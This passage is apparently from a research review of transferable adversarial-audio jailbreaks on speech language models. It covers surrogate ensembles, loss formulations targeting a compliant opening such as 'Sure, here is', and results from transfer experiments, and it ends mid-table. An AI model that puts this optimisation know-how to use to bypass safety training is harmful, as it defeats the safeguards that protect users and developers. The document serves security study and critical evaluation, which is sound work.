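# Surrogate ensembles and randomised audio transformations in transferable speech jailbreaks

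## Speech language models, adversarial audio and what transfer means

A speech language model is a language model that takes spoken audio as input and answers in text or speech. Its developers train it to refuse some requests, and a jailbreak is an input that gets it to answer one of them anyway. Many spoken jailbreaks rely on wording, such as a request presented as part of a story. Others keep the words and add a computed signal to the recording, which changes the model's response although a listener may notice little more than noise. An attacker normally needs the model's parameters to compute that signal, but companies that sell access to their models seldom publish them. The attacker can instead compute the signal on an open model, whose parameters are published, and try it on the closed one. The attack transfers if the signal also works on the closed model.

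Computed signals attract attention partly because jailbreaks written for text often fail when spoken aloud. In *AUDIOJAILBREAK*, Chen, Song and colleagues (2025) used a synthetic voice to read out five kinds of text jailbreak. The average success rate against models that process audio directly was 9.1%, compared with 42.7% when the jailbreaks were written. Wording can still raise the success rate of spoken requests considerably. In *Audio Jailbreaks in Large Audio-Language Models*, Feng, Li Liang and colleagues (2026) tested ten open models and found that setting a harmful request inside a narrative raised success from 7.1% to 37.6%.

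### From waveform to answer

Sound reaches a computer as a waveform, a list of numbers (samples) that trace the air pressure at the microphone. Speech models commonly work at 16,000 samples a second. Most first convert the waveform into a spectrogram, a grid that records how much energy the sound has in each frequency band at each moment. *Robust Speech Recognition via Large-Scale Weak Supervision* (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2022) introduced Whisper, a speech recogniser that uses 80 bands and computes a new column of the grid every 10 milliseconds from a 25-millisecond window of audio, so neighbouring windows overlap.

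Next, the audio encoder turns the audio into the vectors or tokens that the rest of the model reads. Whisper is a speech recogniser, so its second network, the decoder, only writes a transcript. Developers of speech language models often keep Whisper's encoder but connect it to a language model instead. *On The Landscape of Spoken Language Models* (Arora, Chang et al., 2025) describes the usual connection, in which a small adapter reshapes the encoder's output to fit the language model, and the language model reads it alongside any text in the prompt and generates the answer one token at a time.

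The Qwen Team's *Qwen3.5-Omni Technical Report* (2026) describes a recent system that converts ten seconds of speech, or 160,000 samples, into about 1,000 spectrogram columns of 128 bands each. The encoder then compresses these columns to roughly 62 vectors, one for every 160 milliseconds. An attacker can alter any of the samples, but the alterations affect the rest of the model only by changing those vectors.

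Some voice assistants instead use a cascaded system, which runs a speech recogniser first and gives the transcript to an ordinary text model, sometimes with a speech synthesiser at the end. Cascades are a strong baseline, but they add delay, pass recognition errors on to the text model and discard tone of voice. They also limit attackers, because anything added to the audio can reach the text model only as words in a transcript.

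Models without that bottleneck differ in what the encoder passes to the language model. Some use continuous vectors. *JALMBench* (Peng, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of audio jailbreaks, puts SALMONN, Qwen2-Audio and LLaMA-Omni in this group. Others, including SpeechGPT and GLM-4-Voice, use discrete audio tokens. The encoder matches each stretch of sound to an entry in a learned codebook, and the language model processes the entry numbers much as it processes words. The system described in *HyperCLOVA X 8B Omni* (2026) uses both, with a Whisper-based continuous encoder and a tokeniser with 6,561 codes. The encoder and tokeniser each produce 25 outputs a second.

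The difference matters to an attacker because a slight change in the waveform moves a continuous vector slightly, but a discrete token stays the same until the change is large enough to switch it to another code.

### The optimisation problem

A perturbation is a signal added to audio and optimised to change a model's output. Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Audio Adversarial Examples*, set up the problem for speech recognisers, and later work on speech language models has kept its outline. Let x be the original recording, δ the perturbation, M the model and y the output the attacker wants. The loss L measures how far the model is from producing y; it is low when y is likely. The attacker then solves

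minimise over δ: L(M(x + δ), y), subject to |δᵢ| ≤ ε for every sample i.

The bound ε limits how much any one sample may change. This keeps the perturbation quiet and can also help the attack succeed, because a perturbation loud enough to drown out the spoken request leaves the model with no request to answer. The target y is a transcript when the attack is on a recogniser, but for a speech language model it is usually just the opening of a compliant reply, such as "Sure, here is", because the attacker expects a model that has begun to comply to continue. An attacker who only wants to cause errors instead sets y to the correct transcript and maximises its loss.

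Carlini and Wagner attacked DeepSpeech, an open speech recogniser, and made it output the exact sentence they wanted every time. The perturbation's peak was on average 31 decibels below the recording's peak, or about one thirty-fifth of its amplitude.

They could do so because they had gradients. A five-second clip contains 80,000 samples, and the gradient gives the direction in which to change each one and how strongly the loss responds. A computer with access to the model's parameters can calculate all 80,000 values in one backward pass from the loss through the network and the spectrogram step to the samples. Someone who can only submit audio and read the replies would need roughly one trial per sample to estimate the same values. More efficient search methods need fewer trials, but they generally take much longer per example than an attack through a stand-in model, according to *Adversarial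 Attacks and Defences Competition* (2018), a report on a contest between attacks and defences for image models.

Audio suits gradient methods better than text does. In *I am bad*, a study of jailbreaks on SALMONN, Gupta, Khachaturov and Mullins (2025) note that slightly changing a waveform always gives another waveform, while a small step from one word rarely lands on another. Discrete audio tokens bring back part of the difficulty, because the jump between codes has no useful gradient. Some attacks get around this with a two-stage search. Chen and colleagues' method needs exact gradients, so they attack discrete models only with audio optimised on continuous ones.

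### Surrogates, targets and transfer

An attacker who lacks the target model's parameters can use another model's parameters to craft the attack. The classic account, *Transferability in Machine Learning* (Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow, 2016), describes how inputs that fool one model often fool another trained for the same task, even when architecture and training data differ. The attacker in that paper trained a substitute model with the help of 800 queries to the target model. In speech, the attacker can usually download a public model instead of training a substitute.

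The surrogate is the open model whose gradients the attacker uses to optimise the audio. The target is the model on which the attacker tests the finished audio, and it plays no part in the optimisation. An attack transfers when audio optimised only on surrogates succeeds on a target. In *TransferBreaker*, Nafez, Mahdavi and colleagues (2026) apply this definition strictly and allow no queries to the target while they build the perturbation.

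Why should a stranger's gradients be of any use? For a small perturbation the target's loss changes by approximately

L_target(x + δ) − L_target(x) ≈ ∇L_target(x) · δ,

where the right-hand side is the target's own gradient multiplied, sample by sample, with the perturbation and summed. Nafez and colleagues use this approximation to analyse their defence, and it shows what transfer depends on. The attacker chose δ to suit the surrogate's gradient. If the target's gradient points in a similar direction, δ lowers the target's loss too. If the two gradients have nothing to do with each other, the sum comes out near zero, because unrelated directions in 80,000 dimensions are almost always close to perpendicular, and for the target the perturbation is just faint noise.

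How closely the surrogate and target are related matters a great deal, and an unseen target may still be related to the surrogate. Nafez and colleagues' targets are fine-tuned versions of their surrogate models. Two speech language models from different companies may both have started from Whisper's encoder. Transfer between related models is a real danger because many organisations fine-tune public models, but it is weak evidence that an attack would transfer to a target built from scratch.

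### Four goals

Reports of "successful transfer" can refer to very different achievements. It helps to separate four, in roughly rising order of difficulty.

The attacker's least demanding goal is to make the recogniser get the words wrong in any way. The usual measure is word error rate, the number of word substitutions, insertions and deletions in the output divided by the number of words in the true transcript. Nafez and colleagues study this goal. Carlini and Wagner thought this goal usually uninteresting for audio, since an attacker gains little when a recogniser misspells a word.

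For attacks that try to force a chosen transcript, Carlini and Wagner counted only an exact match as success. *Watch What You Pretrain For* (Olivier, Abdullah and Raj, 2022) scores attacks by word, so a score of 50% may mean that half the words in each sentence were right and no sentence was entirely correct.

In a fixed-phrase test of a speech language model, the attack must make the model say one fixed sentence, whatever the user asked. Chen and colleagues run such a test by playing audio after another person's question, and count a success when the reply begins with the fixed sentence.

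The hardest goal is to get the model to answer a request it would otherwise refuse. No single string defines success, so researchers pass the reply to a judge, generally another language model. In JALMBench, the judge rates each reply from 1 to 5 for harmfulness, and a 4 counts as a jailbreak. Chen and colleagues use a classifier instructed to reject replies that are vague or only discuss the behaviour. They need this rule because their optimisation fixes only the opening of the reply, and the model has to supply the substance.

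Corrupting a transcript, producing a chosen transcript and getting a model to comply with a forbidden request are different goals. Abdullah, Warren and colleagues (2020), in *SoK*, a survey of attacks on speech recognisers, use the line "Mary had a little lamb". Suppose an attacker wants the transcript "Mary belittled a lamb" and gets it from the surrogate, but the target transcribes the audio as "Mary had a spittle blam". The target's transcript is wrong, but by the survey's rule the attack has not transferred, because the target did not produce the attacker's text. Now suppose a speech language model is instructed never to recite nursery rhymes, and the attacker optimises for the opening "Sure, here is the next line". The model may say exactly that and then apologise or recite some other poem, so it can produce the fixed phrase without giving the next line.

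Measurements on speech recognisers show the same gap. In experiments by Olivier and colleagues, one set of audio files gave a word error rate of about 91% against the true transcripts on one target, but scored only 6.5% on the sentences the attacker had chosen.

Their explanation is that a more precise goal depends on more of the features a model has learned, and the target must share them all for the attack to transfer. They tested this on an image classifier, first dictating only its top label and then the exact order of its top several labels. Success on the surrogate stayed above 95%, while transfer fell from over 30% to near chance. For speech, they tried an easier goal, which was to add the word "But" at the start of a transcript. These perturbations transferred 18% of the time between five small recognisers, whereas an earlier study had found 0% for whole sentences. The speech comparison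 is looser than the image one because the 0% came from an older recogniser design.

The evidence for the ordering is weaker for speech language models. Chen and colleagues found that their audio transferred to OpenAI's GPT-4o-Audio on the fixed-phrase test but not on harmful requests, but the two tests also differed in where the added audio was placed and what the user had asked.
Achieving a harder goal also doesn't guarantee achieving the easier ones. A jailbreak that relies on a spoken request works only if the model understands the request, so a perturbation that corrupts the transcript may well prevent the jailbreak.

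### Counting successes

Many speech language models pick their words partly at random, so the same file can fail once and succeed the next time. Chen and colleagues therefore play each file ten times and report two numbers. Per-trial success is the share of all attempts that succeed. Any-of-ten success is the share of prompts for which at least one of the ten attempts succeeds. With N prompts,

per-trial success = successful attempts / 10N

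any-of-ten success = prompts with at least one success / N.

The any-of-ten success rate can never be lower than the per-trial rate and may be far higher. If every prompt has an independent 10% chance on each attempt, per-trial success is 10% and any-of-ten success is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. If instead one prompt in ten always works and the others never do, both are 10%. When a paper gives only the any-of-ten figure, readers can't tell whether the attack works occasionally on many prompts or reliably on a few.

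"Best-of-N" attacks also count any success among many attempts, but they change the audio each time, using ordinary edits, such as a different speed or accent, and no gradients. JALMBench allows 600 variants of each request. The attacker has to try these on the target to learn which one works, so a high best-of-N score is weak evidence that audio prepared elsewhere would succeed without such testing.

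### Two aids to transfer

An ensemble attack optimises one perturbation against several surrogates at once. The reasoning is that a perturbation that works on all of them is less likely to exploit a quirk of any one. *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* listed this in 2018 as a way to increase transfer when the attacker cannot query the target.

A randomised transformation makes a random change to the audio at each optimisation step, such as a time shift or added noise, so that the perturbation cannot depend on one exact version of the recording. Qin, Carlini and colleagues (2019), in *Imperceptible, Robust, and Targeted Adversarial Examples for Automatic Speech Recognition*, built perturbations that still worked under simulated environmental distortion, but a perturbation that survives distortion on one model may not work on another.

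## How far audio optimised on one model works on others

An aid to transfer is useful only if it beats the plain method, in which the attacker optimises a perturbation on one surrogate and submits the audio to the target unchanged. Work on speech recognisers between 2020 and 2022 gave little reason to expect this method to work well. Even Olivier and colleagues' one-word insertion usually failed to transfer. *Hearing the Unspoken* (Xie, Cullen and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2022 study by Hadi Abdullah and colleagues for the general finding that attacks optimised towards a chosen transcript are unlikely to transfer between real-world recognisers.

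In theory, jailbreaks looked more likely to transfer than attacks on transcription, because a transcript has to match the attacker's sentence, while a jailbreak succeeds with any wording that complies with the request.

### Ten open targets

Chen and colleagues tested transfer with 50 spoken requests from AdvBench, a widely used list of harmful requests. They optimised perturbations on each of eight open models that take continuous vectors as input, then tested the resulting audio on the other seven and on two models that take discrete tokens, SpeechGPT and ICHIGO. Their method sets no practical limit on loudness when it attacks one request at a time.

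The table gives the lowest and highest success rates across surrogates, in percent. "Direct attack" is the per-trial success rate when the surrogate and the target are the same model. The second column is inferred from the published percentages.

| Target | Requests left out of 50 (inferred) | Direct attack | Transfer, per trial | Transfer, any of ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SALMONN | 3 | 100 | 10.0–36.7 | 33.3–100 |
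| Qwen-Audio | 8 | 82.5 | 2.5–22.5 | 12.5–62.5 |
| BLSP | 13 | 69.2 | 23.1–53.9 | 23.1–53.9 |
| Mini-Omni2 | 23 | 48.7 | 2.2–22.6 | 4.4–47.8 |
| ICHIGO | 27 | – | 14.8–37.0 | 14.8–37.0 |
| LLaMA-Omni | 28 | 53.6 | 10.7–28.6 | 10.7–28.6 |
| LLaSM | 39 | 85.8 | 0.3–3.3 | 2.6–15.4 |
| Mini-Omni | 40 | 40.3 | 11.0–20.3 | 35.0–57.5 |
| SpeechGPT | 44 | – | 1.4–5.0 | 9.1–20.5 |
| Qwen2-Audio | 50 | 83.6 | 0–1.8 | 0–4.0 |

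How well audio transfers varies widely between target models. Audio optimised on Qwen2-Audio worked on that model in 83.6% of attempts. Audio optimised on other models worked on it in at most 1.8%, and three of the seven surrogates produced no successes. LLaSM shows nearly the same drop. BLSP answered between a quarter and a half of the requests, whichever surrogate the audio came from.

The second column matters because Chen and colleagues exclude requests that a target answers without any attack. This rule is sensible but leaves some targets with very few requests. Every any-of-ten figure for SALMONN is 33.3%, 66.7% or 100%, and every per-trial figure is a whole number of thirtieths, which fits three requests played ten times each. Qwen-Audio's any-of-ten figures are all multiples of 12.5%, which fits eight requests. Two figures elsewhere in the table, both for audio optimised on Qwen-Audio,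 fit different totals from the rest of their columns, so these inferred counts don't explain the whole table. If SALMONN's count is right, its 100% means three requests out of three, far too few to support a comparison.

It would also mean that SALMONN had answered the other 47 requests without any attack. The strictest targets keep most of their requests in the test, and three of the four strictest (Qwen2-Audio, SpeechGPT and LLaSM) have the lowest per-trial transfer. Mini-Omni is the exception. Some of the apparent transfer may therefore come from lax targets that would answer after any added noise. The table has no random-noise condition to test this.

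Counting a request as a success if any of ten attempts works also makes transfer look better on models that vary their answers. Audio optimised on Qwen-Audio succeeded on Mini-Omni in 17.3% of attempts, but it succeeded at least once in ten attempts for 57.5% of requests. (If every attempt had had the same independent 17.3% chance, the second figure would have been about 85%, so some requests were much easier than others.) For BLSP, LLaMA-Omni and ICHIGO, the two figures are always identical, as they would be if these models gave the same answer every time.

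### GPT-4o-Audio

None of the eight surrogates produced a success on harmful requests against GPT-4o-Audio, a closed OpenAI model. Chen and colleagues attribute this to safety training and to input and output filters. On the fixed-phrase test, where the phrase was a rude refusal, any-of-ten success ranged from 13% to 34%, depending on the surrogate.

The 13–34% needs cautious interpretation. The attacker's clip contains a voice telling the model to disregard the user's question and say the phrase, so the perturbation only has to strengthen an instruction that is already audible. In the paper's worked example, GPT-4o-Audio disregarded the unperturbed clip and answered the question, then followed the perturbed clip, so the perturbation clearly had an effect there. But getting a model to be rude is very different from getting it to supply help that its developers trained it to withhold. An attacker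 with only one chance to interrupt would also have a lower success rate than the any-of-ten figure.

### Targets that share an audio encoder

If transfer depends on how similar two models are, a shared audio encoder should help. Wang, Na and colleagues (2026) attacked four open models in *GRM*, all of which use the Whisper-Large-v3 encoder. They learned one perturbation per model from 80% of AdvBench's 520 requests and tested it on the remaining 104. They added the perturbation to the spectrogram instead of the waveform and, for three of the models, confined it to the frequency bands that contribute most to the jailbreak relative to their importance for transcription. Each spoken request came with a written prompt telling the model to open its reply with a compliant phrase.

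The four models gave harmful answers to 88.5% of the requests on average when attacked directly. When Wang and colleagues applied perturbations optimised on one model to another, the attack succeeded less often in most pairings, and the target model often became worse at transcribing ordinary speech.

Perturbations from Qwen2.5-Omni were the exception:

| Target of Qwen2.5-Omni's perturbation | Harmful answers, no attack | Harmful answers, transfer | Word error, no attack | Word error, transfer |
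|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-Omni2 | 26.0% | 71.2% | 11.0% | 43.0% |
| MERaLiON | 6.7% | 70.2% | 4.9% | 29.0% |

These are large gains. MERaLiON refused nearly everything without an attack, so its 70% can't be explained by weak safeguards. But the rise in word error suggests a cruder perturbation. Qwen2.5-Omni resisted perturbations confined to a few bands, so Wang and colleagues let this one cover all 128, and they suggest that the wider coverage may partly explain both the transfer and the higher word error. Their other three sources used 48 bands each, so the comparison changes both the source model and the coverage and doesn't show which of them mattered.

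High word error also makes a harmful answer harder to interpret, because a model that mishears the request may comply with something else. In one of the paper's failed attacks, on Qwen2-Audio, the speaker asked for a script to harvest and sell personal data, and the model replied with a step-by-step guide to writing a script for a short film. The judge correctly scored the reply as safe, although it began with the compliant opening that the attack had optimised for.

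Chen, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does the Audio Jailbreak Live?*, ran a smaller comparison and found no transfer in either direction between Qwen2-Audio and LLaMA-Omni. They optimised audio on each model, under a much tighter loudness limit than the one used for the ten-target table, and passed each perturbation unchanged to the other. The result is more informative for Qwen2-Audio, where a direct attack raised success from 0.8% to 76.7%. LLaMA-Omni already answered 41% of the harmful requests without an attack, and a direct attack raised this only to 61%, so a modest transfer effect could easily have gone unnoticed. The ten-target table includes the same pair of models, with 0% transfer into Qwen2-Audio and 14.3% into LLaMA-Omni. The louder perturbations in that table may account for the difference, but the two attacks also differ in other ways.

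*SpeechGuard*, an early study, has a design that could in principle separate the encoder's role from the language model's. Peri, Jayanthi and colleagues (2024) built their own speech language models around a single frozen audio encoder, so its weights were the same in every model. They connected it to two language models, Flan-T5 and Mistral, and also made a version of Mistral with extra safety training on text. Direct attacks succeeded 90% of the time on average. The paper reports that perturbations transfer between models and that some architectures are more vulnerable than others.

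The paper's abstract gives an average of 10% for "transfer attacks", a term the paper uses for two different experiments. One plays audio optimised on one model to another model. The other reuses a perturbation on a different spoken request to the same model, which requires access to that model's gradients. So the 10% average is not a rate of transfer between models.

### Recognisers inside and outside a family

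The clearest case of transfer stopping at a boundary comes from speech recognisers. Xie and colleagues attacked them with the least demanding goal, which was to make the transcript wrong in any way. Their attack takes the start of an utterance, uses a language model to predict the next words, and feeds both to a small network that generates three seconds of noise 20 decibels quieter than the speech. They trained that network against wav2vec 2.0, a recogniser that works directly on the waveform, and then tested it on HuBERT, which has a similar design.

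At the strongest setting, noise trained against wav2vec 2.0 raised that model's word error rate from about 2% to 35.6%, and HuBERT's from about 2% to 19.1%. Noise trained against HuBERT raised HuBERT's rate to 21.2% and wav2vec 2.0's to 12.0%. Over twelve combinations of listening time and delay, the word error rate after transfer averaged 11.3% from wav2vec 2.0 to HuBERT and 8.4% the other way. Within this family, noise trained on a single surrogate can therefore cause substantial errors in another model, but the effect depends heavily on timing, and one setting with HuBERT as surrogate reached only 3.9%.

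The effect almost disappeared on Whisper-small. Xie and colleagues tried four attacks: their network trained on each of the two surrogates, a version that received the target's upcoming words instead of a prediction, and a universal perturbation, the same for every utterance. Whisper-small's word error was about 4% without an attack. No attack changed it by more than about 1.5 percentage points, and the averages were between 4.4% and 4.6%. In the three seconds under attack, the median word error was zero in every test.

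The language model's predictions don't explain why the attacks failed on Whisper, because supplying the real words didn't help. The network's design doesn't explain it either, because the universal perturbation also failed, even though it had raised HuBERT's word error to 8.5% on average. That leaves something about Whisper itself. But the experiment didn't include a direct attack on Whisper-small under the same loudness limit, so it can't show whether the model has different weaknesses or is simply hard to disturb with this much noise.

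### Should shared features make audio transfer?

The usual argument for expecting transfer is that models trained on similar data learn similar features, and that a perturbation which exploits those features should therefore work on all of them. It needs four premises:

1. The perturbation works on the surrogate by changing features that are useful for understanding speech in general, and doesn't depend on accidents of the surrogate's weights.
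2. The target has learned the same features.
3. The same change to the waveform moves those features in the same direction in both models.
4. The rest of the target turns the changed features into the output the attacker wants.

The first premise is uncertain. Chen, Kim and colleagues optimised some of their audio under two other loudness limits, one tighter and one looser than in their main experiments. These attacks succeeded 84% and 76% of the time during optimisation. When the researchers restarted Qwen2-Audio with the same weights and submitted the finished audio, success fell to 32% and 40%. They haven't found the cause, and they based their results on the limit at which the attack kept working after a restart. Still, the drop at the other two limits shows that some perturbations depend on more than general features of speech.

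A direct test of this premise would use two models that differ only in their training seed, the number that fixes random choices such as a network's starting weights. Such models should share nearly every general feature and differ mainly in features that arose by chance. No two of the speech language models above differ only in seed, so we can learn little from failed transfers between them about how much the seed alone matters.

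The evidence for the second premise is better, at least among closely related models. Attacks transfer between wav2vec 2.0 and HuBERT, including a universal perturbation that isn't tailored to the utterance. In the ten-target table, Mini-Omni and its successor Mini-Omni2 are each other's best surrogate by per-trial success. But a close relationship between models doesn't reliably predict transfer. Audio optimised on Qwen-Audio never worked on its successor, Qwen2-Audio, and in *GRM*, success fell in most pairings despite a common encoder design.

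Xie and colleagues offer several possible reasons for Whisper's resistance. Whisper takes a spectrogram as input, while wav2vec 2.0 and HuBERT take the waveform. Its developers trained it on 680,000 hours of labelled speech, which may have made it less sensitive to local distortion. Its encoder covers 30 seconds at once, so clean speech on either side of the noise can help it recover the missing words. All of these reasons are plausible, but Whisper-small differs from the surrogates in all these ways at once, so the experiment can't show which matters most.

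Comparing transfer in both directions is a simple check on the third premise. For small perturbations, transfer depends on how closely the two models' gradients align, and that alignment is the same whichever model is the surrogate. If two models share a weakness in the sense of premise 3, it should therefore help attacks from either model to the other. This is only a rough expectation, because large perturbations can break the rule.

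Qwen2-Audio doesn't fit that expectation. Chen and colleagues suggest that transfer to it is low because its developers trained it on private data, but a likelier explanation is that it refuses more firmly. A perturbation would then have to lower its loss much further before it complied. Optimising directly on Qwen2-Audio can lower the loss that far, but optimising on other models apparently can't. By the inferred counts, it was the only model in the table that refused all 50 requests without an attack. If private data had given it unusual features, audio optimised on it should also have failed on other models. Instead, that audio worked on 46.2% of requests to BLSP and at least once on half of those to Mini-Omni, much like audio from the other surrogates.

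This is a failure of the fourth premise, because the perturbation may affect the target without producing the intended output. Several differences between models could cause this. Whisper's decoder uses the previous words to predict each new one, so context can override a few corrupted sounds. Recognisers in the wav2vec 2.0 family make a separate decision for each short frame of audio, which gives noise many individual decisions to disrupt. Vocabulary may also matter, because those recognisers output single letters while Whisper outputs pieces of words, and an attack tuned to disturb letter-by-letter decisions has no exact equivalent in Whisper. Xie and colleagues' experiment changes decoder and vocabulary together, so it can't separate their effects.

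For jailbreaks, vocabulary probably matters less, since the opening "Sure, here is" means the same however a model divides it into tokens. Discrete audio tokens don't by themselves prevent transfer. ICHIGO and SpeechGPT both use them, yet per-trial transfer reached 37% on ICHIGO and only 5% on SpeechGPT. ICHIGO's best surrogate was LLaMA-Omni, and both build on Llama language models, which suggests that a shared language model may help, though a single pairing can't establish it.

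Models may also differ in the frequencies they rely on. Wang and colleagues found that the bands most useful for a jailbreak vary from model to model, and they take the poor transfer as a sign that models respond differently to changes in frequency. The attack is sensitive to the choice of bands. When the researchers used a faster variant of Whisper to help choose the bands for LLaMA-Omni2, the new selection overlapped with the old one by only 28%, and direct success fell from 81.7% to 54.9%.

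Chen, Kim and colleagues give reasons to doubt that each model has its own special frequencies. They removed one frequency band at a time from finished perturbations for Qwen2-Audio. The highest frequencies seemed to matter most, but the ranking closely followed each band's share of the perturbation's energy (rank correlation 0.95). When they redrew the eight bands to hold equal energy, removing any one band cut success from roughly three-quarters to between 7% and 16%. In a pilot with 20 requests, they also optimised new perturbations on restricted sets of frequencies. Random sets covering about half the spectrum succeeded 86% of the time on average, against 75% for a set chosen by *GRM*'s rule. The pilot is too small to rank the two, and it didn't test *GRM*'s own attack.

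An attack can apparently use many different parts of the spectrum, but once finished it needs nearly all the parts it used. So it could fail on a target that is less sensitive than the surrogate in one frequency region, even if no band is special to either model.

Surrogate ensembles and randomised audio transformations can address only some of these failures. They may make a perturbation less dependent on one model or one exact waveform, but neither offers an obvious way past a target model that registers the perturbation and still refuses.

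## Optimising against several surrogate models at once

An ensemble attack is meant to stop a perturbation from relying on the quirks of a single surrogate. Attackers first used the idea on image classifiers, and *Towards the Transferable Audio Adversarial Attack via Ensemble Methods* (Guo, Sun and colleagues, 2023) applied it to speech recognisers. The benefit depends on how the attacker combines the surrogates and how much they actually differ.

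### Four ways to combine surrogates

Suppose there are K surrogates, and let L_k(δ) be the loss of surrogate k. The simplest ensemble attack averages the losses:

minimise over δ: w₁L₁(δ) + … + w_K L_K(δ), subject to |δᵢ| ≤ ε for every sample i.

The weights w add up to 1 and are usually equal. The gradient of the weighted sum of the surrogates' losses is the weighted average of their gradients, so each optimisation step is a compromise between the surrogates.

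An attacker can instead average the models' outputs and compute a single loss from the result, as if the surrogates were one model. This can give a different result from averaging their losses. If one surrogate gives the attacker's phrase a probability of 98% and another gives it 2%, the average is 50%, the same as if both had given it 50%. The usual loss is the negative logarithm of the probability, and its average over the two surrogates is 1.97 in the uneven case but only 0.69 in the even one. Averaging losses therefore puts more weight on the surrogate that gives the phrase a low probability, whereas averaging probabilities produces the same loss in both cases.

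The attacker can also use the surrogates in sequence, updating the perturbation for one model, then updating the result for the next, and cycling through the set. Each gradient then reflects the previous updates.

The most cautious option is to optimise the worst case:

minimise over δ: the largest of L₁(δ), …, L_K(δ).

All the effort then goes into whichever surrogate currently resists most.

### A recording with two samples

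A small example shows how much the choice can matter. Suppose a recording has only two samples, so a perturbation is a pair of numbers, each between −0.5 and 0.5. Each model multiplies the two numbers by fixed coefficients and adds the results to get a score, and the attack succeeds on a model if the score is at least 0.4. Surrogate A has coefficients (3, 1) and surrogate B has (−2, 1). The attacker wants to succeed on an unseen target, C, with coefficients (−1, 1). D is another possible target, with coefficients (1, −1).

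| What the attacker optimises | Perturbation | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A alone | (0.5, 0.5) | 2.0 | −0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| B alone | (−0.5, 0.5) | −1.0 | 1.5 | 1.0 | −1.0 |
| Average score of A and B | (0.5, 0.5) | 2.0 | −0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Average loss of A and B | (0.13, 0.5) | 0.88 | 0.25 | 0.37 | −0.37 |
| Worst case of A and B | (0, 0.5) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 |

Averaging the scores gives the same perturbation as attacking A alone, because A responds more strongly to the first number than B does. The fourth row uses a common loss, log(1 + e^(−score)), which flattens out as the score rises. Once A's score is high, raising it further reduces the loss very little, so B has more influence on the perturbation. The result still narrowly fails against C. The worst-case perturbation succeeds against C because it leaves the first number at zero, where A and B respond in opposite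 ways, and puts everything into the second, where they respond in the same way.

Changing the weights doesn't easily fix the average score. If A's weight is above 40%, the best perturbation is (0.5, 0.5), and if it is below 40%, the best is (−0.5, 0.5). The models' opposing effects on the first number cancel only at exactly 40%. Alternating between A and B can work better. If each step moves both numbers by 0.1 in the direction that improves the current model's score, the first number goes up and down while the second keeps rising, and after three rounds the perturbation is (0, 0.5).

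An ensemble can still do worse than a single surrogate. An attacker who happened to pick B alone would have scored 1.0 on C, twice the worst-case result. Using the ensemble avoids the risk of picking A alone.

Optimising against both surrogates doesn't prevent failure on D. Raising the second number improves the scores on A and B, but D requires the opposite change. Every method in the table raises that number to 0.5, which leaves D's score at zero or below. No way of combining A and B could reveal this problem, because neither contains the necessary information.

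Worst-case optimisation also has a weakness. If the attacker adds a third surrogate with coefficients (0, −1), no perturbation gets a positive score on all three. The best worst-case score is then zero, which the attacker gets by leaving the recording unchanged.

### Different vocabularies

Sound classifiers trained on the same ten labels each produce ten scores, which are easy to average. Speech language models score every token in a vocabulary, and vocabularies differ in length between models. The same position can also stand for a common word in one model and a word fragment in another, so adding the scores position by position would be meaningless.

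Translating one vocabulary into another wouldn't fully solve the problem, because models also split the same text into tokens differently. The opening "Sure, here is" might take four tokens in one model and five in another, so their third predictions would be for different parts of the phrase.

Each model can still assign a probability to the whole phrase by multiplying the probabilities of its own tokens. This gives one loss per model, which the attacker can average after making the losses comparable. A loss summed over tokens tends to be larger for a model that uses more of them, and dividing by the number of tokens doesn't correct for differences in the models' confidence. As with A and B, the model with the steepest loss can dominate an equally weighted average.

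Recognisers pose a similar problem because they are trained with different losses. Some use connectionist temporal classification, which sums the probabilities of all the ways to align a text with the audio. In *Zero-Query Adversarial Attack on Black-box Automatic Speech Recognition Systems*, the main ensemble study on recognisers, Fang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) computed each surrogate's loss using a method suited to its type.

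### When four surrogates count as fewer

Extra surrogates help only if their quirks differ. Many speech language models use some version of Whisper's encoder. Suppose several surrogates use the same encoder with the same weights. The audio can reach each language model only through that encoder, so the gradient for surrogate k splits into two factors:

∇L_k(δ) = Jᵀg_k.

J measures how each number in the encoder's output changes with each audio sample, and g_k measures how surrogate k's loss changes with the encoder's output. At any given perturbation, only g_k differs between surrogates. If the encoder is too sensitive to some meaningless pattern in the sound, that sensitivity enters every surrogate's gradient through J, and adding surrogates to the ensemble does not steer the attack away from exploiting it. The perturbation may then fail on a target with a different encoder, however many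 surrogates it worked on.

A standard formula for averages gives a feel for the cost. Suppose each gradient consists of a useful part that all models share plus a quirk, and the quirks of any two surrogates have correlation ρ. Averaging K surrogates then suppresses the quirks as well as

K / (1 + (K − 1)ρ)

unrelated surrogates would. If ρ is 0.5, four surrogates count as 1.6, and no number of them would ever count as more than two. The 0.5 is only an illustration, and for speech language models the true figure may be higher or lower.

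It probably isn't close to 1. The four models in *GRM* all use the Whisper-Large-v3 encoder, but most pairings made poor surrogates for one another. The components after the encoder clearly matter, and so does any fine-tuning of the encoder.

The best direct evidence on surrogate diversity comes from *Escaping the Linearity Trap* (2026), which describes attacks on detectors of AI-generated singing. An ensemble of two sizes of the same model, WavLM, reached only 57.1% on a detector from a different family. The best pair combined a WavLM model with a wav2vec model, which had learned from unlabelled audio in a different way. Adding a third surrogate gave a negligible further gain. Surrogates can also be too different, according to the paper, which fits the toy example, where one contrary surrogate stopped the attack altogether. These detectors only have to tell real from fake, so the percentages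 are weak evidence about jailbreaks, but the pattern is still a reason to consider what a new surrogate adds, not just how many there are.

### Household commands

Fang and colleagues call their method ZQ-Attack, for "zero-query", because it never queries the target while building the audio. The goal is to make a recogniser transcribe a song as a short household command, such as "turn off the light", and an attempt succeeds only if the transcription matches the command exactly.

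The attack uses four small recognisers from Nvidia's NeMo collection as surrogates. Two are convolutional networks, which are good at picking up local patterns in sound, and two use Transformers, which are better at relating distant parts of a recording. The attack goes through the four in random order. For each one, it computes gradients at the current perturbation and at the versions already updated for earlier surrogates, then averages the results. This takes ten gradient calculations per round, compared with four for a plain average. The method also adds a little random noise at each step, so it isn't a pure ensemble attack.

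All ten commands worked on 16 open recognisers and four online transcription services. To see what the ensemble contributed, the researchers repeated the attack with fewer surrogates, using one song and the same ten commands:

| Surrogates | Combinations tried | Average success | Perturbation, compared with four surrogates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 81.25% | 5.35 decibels louder |
| 2 | 6 | 98.75% | 2.98 decibels louder |
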